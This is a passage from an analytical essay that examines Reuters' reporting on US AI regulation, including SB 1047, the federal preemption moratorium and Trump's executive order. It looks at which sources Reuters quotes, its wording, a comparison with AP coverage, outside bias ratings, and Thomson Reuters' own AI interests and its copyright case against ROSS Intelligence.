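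Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was missing from all three stories. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had attacked the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June 2025, less than four weeks before the Senate vote. Reuters had covered his article in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). That story relayed material from the New York Times, but anyone with access to the newspaper could check it.

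The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Amodei's own, stronger phrase, "far too blunt an instrument". The Star ran two paragraphs of the Reuters story. A longer version on the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News's site includes the warning that a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy.

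Morgan and Shepardson were not wrong, since "major AI companies" need not mean all of them. Anthropic also agreed with part of the case for preemption. Amodei wanted a federal standard for transparency, and in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* he calls the motives behind the moratorium "understandable". The disagreement was about whether Congress should remove state laws before passing a replacement, as the moratorium would have done. Reuters' sentence obscured this, because a company can want a single federal law and still oppose a moratorium.

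Other outlets covered the same vote a little better. In CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, Duffy wrote that "some tech leaders" wanted a single federal law. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, neither of which appears in the July Reuters story.

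Transformer noticed that the leaked draft's argument about interstate commerce closely resembled one that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. Reuters quoted the draft's argument and, two days later, named the firm as a supporter of preemption, but did not connect the two. The resemblance does not prove that the firm influenced the draft, but reporting it would have told readers more than another general statement that the industry wanted preemption.

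The draft also blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, so the White House was probably accusing someone in the AI industry of encouraging these laws. That would suggest the industry was not united against them. Reuters did not quote the line, and the White House removed it before Trump signed.

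The differences became more obvious in 2026. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying for state laws they preferred. In June, Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position. Six days before the Axios article, Reuters had written that "tech firms" praised the House draft on preemption. It quoted praise only from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and did not mention OpenAI's or Anthropic's views.

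These Reuters stories on preemption report what some companies wanted, but none gives a figure for what any company spent on lobbying or gave to political campaigns. Bloomberg Government described the December order as the culmination of "months of lobbying by AI companies".

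## Who is quoted, how stories are worded and who owns Reuters

The mistaken "or" in the SB 1047 stories favored the bill's opponents, but one mistake is not evidence of slant, since reporters also make mistakes that favor nobody. A pattern of such mistakes across several stories would be stronger evidence, and it would be more worrying if the pattern matched the owner's interests.

### Who speaks in six stories

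The table is an original count of the people and organisations whose views on AI rules appear in six Reuters stories. Each counts once per story, and quotations from documents do not count. "For" means supporting the rules in question or the states' right to make them, so an opponent of preemption counts as "for".

| Story | Quoted, for | Quoted, against | Only paraphrased, for | Only paraphrased, against |
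|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues, October 2023 | Biden, Tegmark | NetChoice | Schumer, an unnamed official | None |
| Tong, August 2024 | None | Casado | Wiener, Musk, Anthropic | Pelosi, Google, OpenAI, Meta |
| Shepardson and Tong, September 2024 | Wiener | Newsom, Chamber of Progress | Musk, Anthropic | Pelosi, Google, OpenAI, Meta |
| Shepardson, January 2025 | None | None | None | None |
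| Morgan and Shepardson, July 2025 | Cantwell, Sanders, Blackburn | None | 17 Republican governors | Google, OpenAI |
| Reuters on the paused order, November 2025 | Greene, Klobuchar, Weissman | None | State lawmakers and attorneys general | Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |

The table omits Bradley Tusk, an investor in the 2023 story who welcomed Biden's order but doubted that companies would comply. Reuters directly quoted 13 other speakers, nine for and four against. Among the speakers it only paraphrased, nine were for and 13 against.

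The totals don't show how the balance of quoted speakers changed between events. Three of the four speakers quoted in the August 2024 story on SB 1047 opposed the bill, while all six quoted in the 2025 stories on preemption opposed preemption. A newsroom that consistently favoured either the AI industry or regulation would be unlikely to have produced both the 2024 and 2025 coverage.

Circumstances explain some of this. After a 99 to 1 vote, most of the senators available for comment were on the winning side. In November 2025 the White House had no comment on the pause, while Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, had already posted her objections on X. But Ted Cruz had argued for the moratorium for weeks, and the July story describes his failed compromise without giving his reasons for wanting one. The Associated Press was fairer without quoting anyone. O'Brien's *Senate strikes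 AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* paraphrased both the supporters' argument that varied state laws would make it harder for American firms to compete with China and the opponents' argument that the measure was a gift to an industry avoiding accountability.

The August 2024 story is harder to excuse. Its only direct quotation came from Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who said the bill had "the most bipartisan, broad opposition I've ever seen". The Assembly had just passed the bill, so the remark needed a challenge or a reply. Tong paraphrased Scott Wiener, the bill's author, two sentences earlier, but on a different point. She also didn't mention that Casado's firm invests in AI companies, although Reuters had disclosed in 2023 that Tusk's firm did.

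Counting the speakers in a story doesn't show how much space each received. The veto story quotes 100 words from Governor Newsom, 27 from Wiener and 11 from Chamber of Progress. This is less lopsided than it looks, because the story was about Newsom's decision and he used about a third of those words to concede that California might need to act.

None of the six stories quoted a company that builds advanced AI models. Investors and trade groups spoke for the industry, and reporters summarised the companies' positions. Companies often prefer this, but it meant Google and OpenAI did not have to defend a position in their own words.

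The stories also quote no independent researchers. Of the 14 people and organisations quoted, including Tusk, eight were politicians, two investors, two trade groups and two from advocacy organisations. Max Tegmark, one of the advocates, is also an MIT physicist who does AI research, but Reuters introduced him as president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. The lack of independent researchers mattered most for SB 1047. Newsom's main objection was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and a computer scientist with no stake in the bill could have told readers whether that was true.

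The count covers only six stories, and Reuters' clients may have shortened some of them. The copy of the July 2025 story comes from techpartner.news, an Australian trade site, and could be missing a defender of the moratorium quoted in the original.

### Wording and stock sentences

Both SB 1047 stories call the bill "contentious" in the headline and "hotly contested" in the first sentence. These descriptions were accurate, since large companies and prominent Democrats opposed the bill while Elon Musk supported it. But they slightly help opponents, because vetoing a bill described as contested sounds more reasonable than vetoing one described as passed by the legislature. "Hotly contested" also takes up space in the first sentence that could have gone to what the bill required.

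The veto story's opening is ambiguous. Shepardson and Tong wrote that Newsom vetoed the bill "after the tech industry raised objections", then added "saying it could drive AI companies from the state and hinder innovation", which could refer to either Newsom or the industry. The August story clearly attributed nearly the same words to the companies, so the reporters probably copied the phrase without noticing the ambiguity. Newsom's stated reasons appear in the second paragraph.

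Opening with the industry could be read as favouring it, but it also suggests that Newsom gave in to lobbying, which his office would not have liked. The opening may even have reflected his thinking better than his veto message did. He had told a conference earlier that month that the proposal could "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

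The most questionable sentence, in the November 2025 story, says the draft order "shows how far Trump is willing to go to help AI companies" escape varied state laws that, in their view, hold back innovation. Nobody quoted in the story said this. Reuters' *Standards & Values* warns against unattributed opinion, and a claim about a president's motive is an opinion unless the reporter has evidence for it. The order's stated aim was American dominance in AI. In the sentence's defense, the 2008 Reuters handbook allows analysis in ordinary news stories if established facts support it, and the order would certainly have helped AI companies. Reuters could therefore have written that the order "would help AI companies".

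The same sentence uses "patchwork", the industry's favourite word for state AI laws, without quotation marks. It therefore favours the companies in how it describes the laws, even though it leans against Trump in how it explains his motive. The story then ends with Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calling Trump "the industry's well-paid waterboy", a line Reuters could have cut without losing any information. Reuters gave no evidence that anyone had paid Trump, and as far as readers could tell, it had asked the White House to comment only on the pause.

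Reuters also reuses a stock sentence about the risks of AI. In the September 2024 veto story, which Shepardson worked on, Reuters wrote that generative AI had spurred excitement as well as fears of lost jobs, disrupted elections and systems that might "overpower humans and have catastrophic effects". Shepardson's January 2025 story on Trump's revocation of Biden's order used a slightly longer version of the sentence, but it mentioned only fears of lost jobs "or other negative consequences".

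Two sentences are too few to show whether Reuters toned down the dangers on the day Trump took office, and the difference between them has other possible explanations. SB 1047 was about catastrophic risks, so the longer list suited it better, and the line about elections was less timely two months after an election. The January story was also short and written in a hurry, and it had already mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear risks two paragraphs earlier. To find a trend, someone would have to trace the stock sentence through dozens of stories before and after the inauguration and see whether the milder version replaced the stronger one regardless of subject.

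Oddly, both versions use "fears", one of the words that Reuters' own rules warn against.

### The Associated Press on the same veto

AP covered the SB 1047 veto with the same statements and a similar deadline, but its wording favours the bill much more openly than Reuters' does. AP called SB 1047 a "landmark bill" and the veto a "major blow" to efforts to rein in the industry, and later described the outcome as another win for big tech companies. It attributed none of these descriptions to a source. AP also stated as fact that the United States was behind Europe in regulating AI, whereas Reuters, reporting on Biden's order a year earlier, had attributed that claim to Tegmark.

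AP chose better people to quote. Besides Newsom and Wiener, it quoted Nancy Pelosi, who claimed the bill would "kill California tech", and two people from outside politics. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI over what he saw as its disregard for AI risks. He was hardly neutral, but he knew how AI companies work and no longer depended on one. The other was Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works with lawmakers on technology bills, who predicted that other states would copy the proposal.

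AP also included three facts that would have helped Reuters' readers. In describing which models the bill covered, it used "and" where Reuters wrongly used "or". It reported that no existing model had reached the threshold. Reuters mentioned only "leading experts" who would advise Newsom, while AP named Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist, and noted that she had opposed the bill.

Reuters' wording was more neutral than the AP's, but readers of the AP story would have understood the bill better and learned that one of the governor's new advisers had already taken a side.

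### Outside ratings

Several organisations rate news outlets for political bias, and Reuters does well with them. One of them, the US company AllSides, puts Reuters in its "Center" category on its rating page *Reuters*, with a score of -0.78, where negative numbers lean left. AllSides combines a blind survey, in which people across the political spectrum rate stories without knowing which outlet published them, with an editorial review, in which a panel with left, centre and right members reads an outlet's work together.

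The latest blind survey, of 381 people in March and April 2026, rated Reuters -0.47. A survey of 401 people in April 2024 had rated it -1.61, in the "Lean Left" category. AllSides then ran two editorial reviews and kept the Center rating. A shift of that size in two years may reflect the particular stories people saw more than any change at Reuters, and AllSides warns that a survey shows only a small snapshot.

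The 2024 reviewers noticed some slanted language about Trump, such as a story in which he was "complaining" about aid to Ukraine. The November 2025 remark about how far Trump would go is a similar lapse. AllSides' *Media Bias*, a list of its ratings, has AP as "Lean Left", which fits the difference between the two veto stories.

Ad Fontes Media, another US rating company, uses panels of three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, to score individual articles. Its *Reuters Bias and Reliability* gives the agency -1.39 for bias on a scale from -42 to +42, and 44.97 for reliability on a scale from 0 to 64, where scores above 36 are generally good. Bias scores for the 25 most recent articles listed range from -8.67, for a story on the end of Elon Musk's government cost-cutting project, to +0.67. None of the 25 is about AI regulation. One is about AI, a report on sexualised images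 made by the chatbot Grok, and it scored zero for bias.

In April 2025, AllSides studied Reuters' choice of subjects using 140 articles from its home page over two weeks. More than half were about the economy. The reviewers found little bias except on immigration, where most of the sources quoted criticised the enforcement agency ICE. AI was not among the four leading topics AllSides listed.

These ratings are weak evidence about AI policy coverage, partly because of the small number of AI stories and partly because both companies measure bias from left to right, while the dispute over AI rules does not divide that way. Greene and Blackburn, both Republicans, opposed preemption alongside Democrats such as Amy Klobuchar, while Pelosi sided with Google against a Democratic bill. An outlet could favour AI companies in every story and still score near zero. AllSides also does not rate accuracy,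 and neither company explicitly rates editorial standards, as Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, pointed out.

### What Thomson Reuters has at stake

News is a small part of Thomson Reuters, the company that owns Reuters. For the third quarter of 2026, Thomson Reuters reported revenue of $1,833 million, of which Reuters brought in $232 million, or about 13%. The division that serves lawyers and governments brought in $788 million.

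That division increasingly sells AI. Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes CoCounsel, an AI assistant that does legal research and drafts documents, and a legal language model the company is building from its own material. The company invested more than $200 million in AI in 2024. By the last quarter of 2025, generative AI accounted for about 28% of the underlying value of its contracts, up from 24% three months earlier, according to The Star's *Thomson Reuters reports fourth-quarter revenue rise, shares slip* (2026).

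Reuters also earns money from AI companies. Its revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026 because of higher licence fees for the use of news in AI training, according to the Austrian report *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (trend.at, 2026). Similar licensing deals were the main reason for growth in late 2025, when Reuters was reporting on the draft order, according to the financial website Finviz. In January 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced an alliance on trustworthy AI with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business. All of these companies, or their parents, appear in Reuters' coverage of AI.

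Thomson Reuters also lobbies on AI policy. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) disclosed $70,000 in lobbying income from the company for the first three months of 2025. The issues included AI legislation, regulation and the federal action plan, along with data privacy, tax and access to public records. Four filings to January 2026 total $280,000, according to congress.wiki, which compiles such disclosures. The sums are tiny for a company of this size, and the filing does not show what Thomson Reuters asked Congress to do.

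The company has conflicting interests in AI regulation, so it is hard to say which rules it would want. As a seller of AI products it might prefer fewer rules, although SB 1047 would probably not have applied to it, since a legal language model is unlikely to need $100 million of computing. As a publisher it wants strong copyright protection. As a seller of legal research it may benefit from a patchwork of state laws, because more complicated rules give lawyers and compliance departments more reason to pay for help. Its annual report describes growing regulatory complexity as an opportunity. It would be difficult to serve all these interests by slanting the news. Copyright is the exception, because the company had already gone to court over it.

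### The ROSS case and the question of disclosure

ROSS Intelligence was a legal research start-up founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto. Its search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train the search engine, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages labelled by how well they answered it. The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors attach to court opinions. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS said it closed its platform in January 2021 because of the cost of the case.

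In September 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that a jury should decide whether ROSS had made "fair use" of the headnotes, which copyright law allows without permission. In February 2025 he changed his mind and found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. A federal appeals court upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which the headnotes were original enough for copyright and ROSS had used them to build a direct competitor.

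The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters against ROSS was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. How widely it applies is uncertain, because ROSS's system only retrieved existing passages and did not generate text. Some copyright specialists think the ruling was wrong. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. ROSS had also cited a Justice Department statement on federal AI policy in its defence, and Thomson Reuters told the court that the statement did not help ROSS, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

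In Reuters' story on Biden's 2023 order, Mason and colleagues wrote briefly that writers and artists had sued tech companies over AI training and that the companies relied on a fair use defence. They did not mention that Reuters' owner was fighting over the same defence in court.

The newsroom knew about the connection. About five weeks earlier, Brittain had reported for Reuters, in *Thomson Reuters AI copyright dispute must go to trial, judge says*, that the ROSS case raised "what could be a pivotal question" for disputes over generative AI. The story covered a ruling that denied Thomson Reuters an early win, identified the company as Reuters' parent and included ROSS's arguments. Brittain (2025) disclosed the ownership again when Bibas reversed himself. Reuters therefore tells readers about its interest when the case is the subject.

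Reuters' written rules probably did not require a disclosure in its story on the order. The handbook's rule on identifying sister companies applies to stories that report on them or quote their officials, and this story did neither. The current standards require journalists to disclose conflicts of interest to a manager, but that does not inform readers. AP goes further, ending its SB 1047 story with a disclosure of its licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, even though the story mentions OpenAI only as Kokotajlo's former employer.

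The 2023 story should have included a similar line, because the owner stood to gain if courts rejected the defence that the story described. The line would have taken about fifteen words. Leaving it out did little harm, since the passage gave both sides' positions and was a minor part of a long article. The licensing income raises the same question about later stories. If Google or OpenAI was paying for Reuters' news in November 2025, Reuters should have said so in a story about what those companies wanted from the government.

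Reuters addresses such worries through the Trust Principles and the rules based on them. Its journalists may not alter coverage to suit the commercial interests of Thomson Reuters, and colleagues outside the newsroom who complain about a story must make a reasoned case that it is wrong or unbalanced. Thomson Reuters also requires its directors to have due regard to the principles. The first principle says that no single interest may control Reuters, which is in some tension with the investment company Woodbridge being the controlling shareholder of Thomson Reuters, and the trustees exist partly to compensate for that.

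These rules are aimed at managers who try to influence stories. They do less to prevent omissions that nobody ordered, such as the missing line about ROSS. They may even encourage some omissions, because the 2008 handbook says that Reuters does not, as a rule, start its own reporting on Reuters. If that is still the practice, readers will need another source to learn what Thomson Reuters is asking Congress for on AI.
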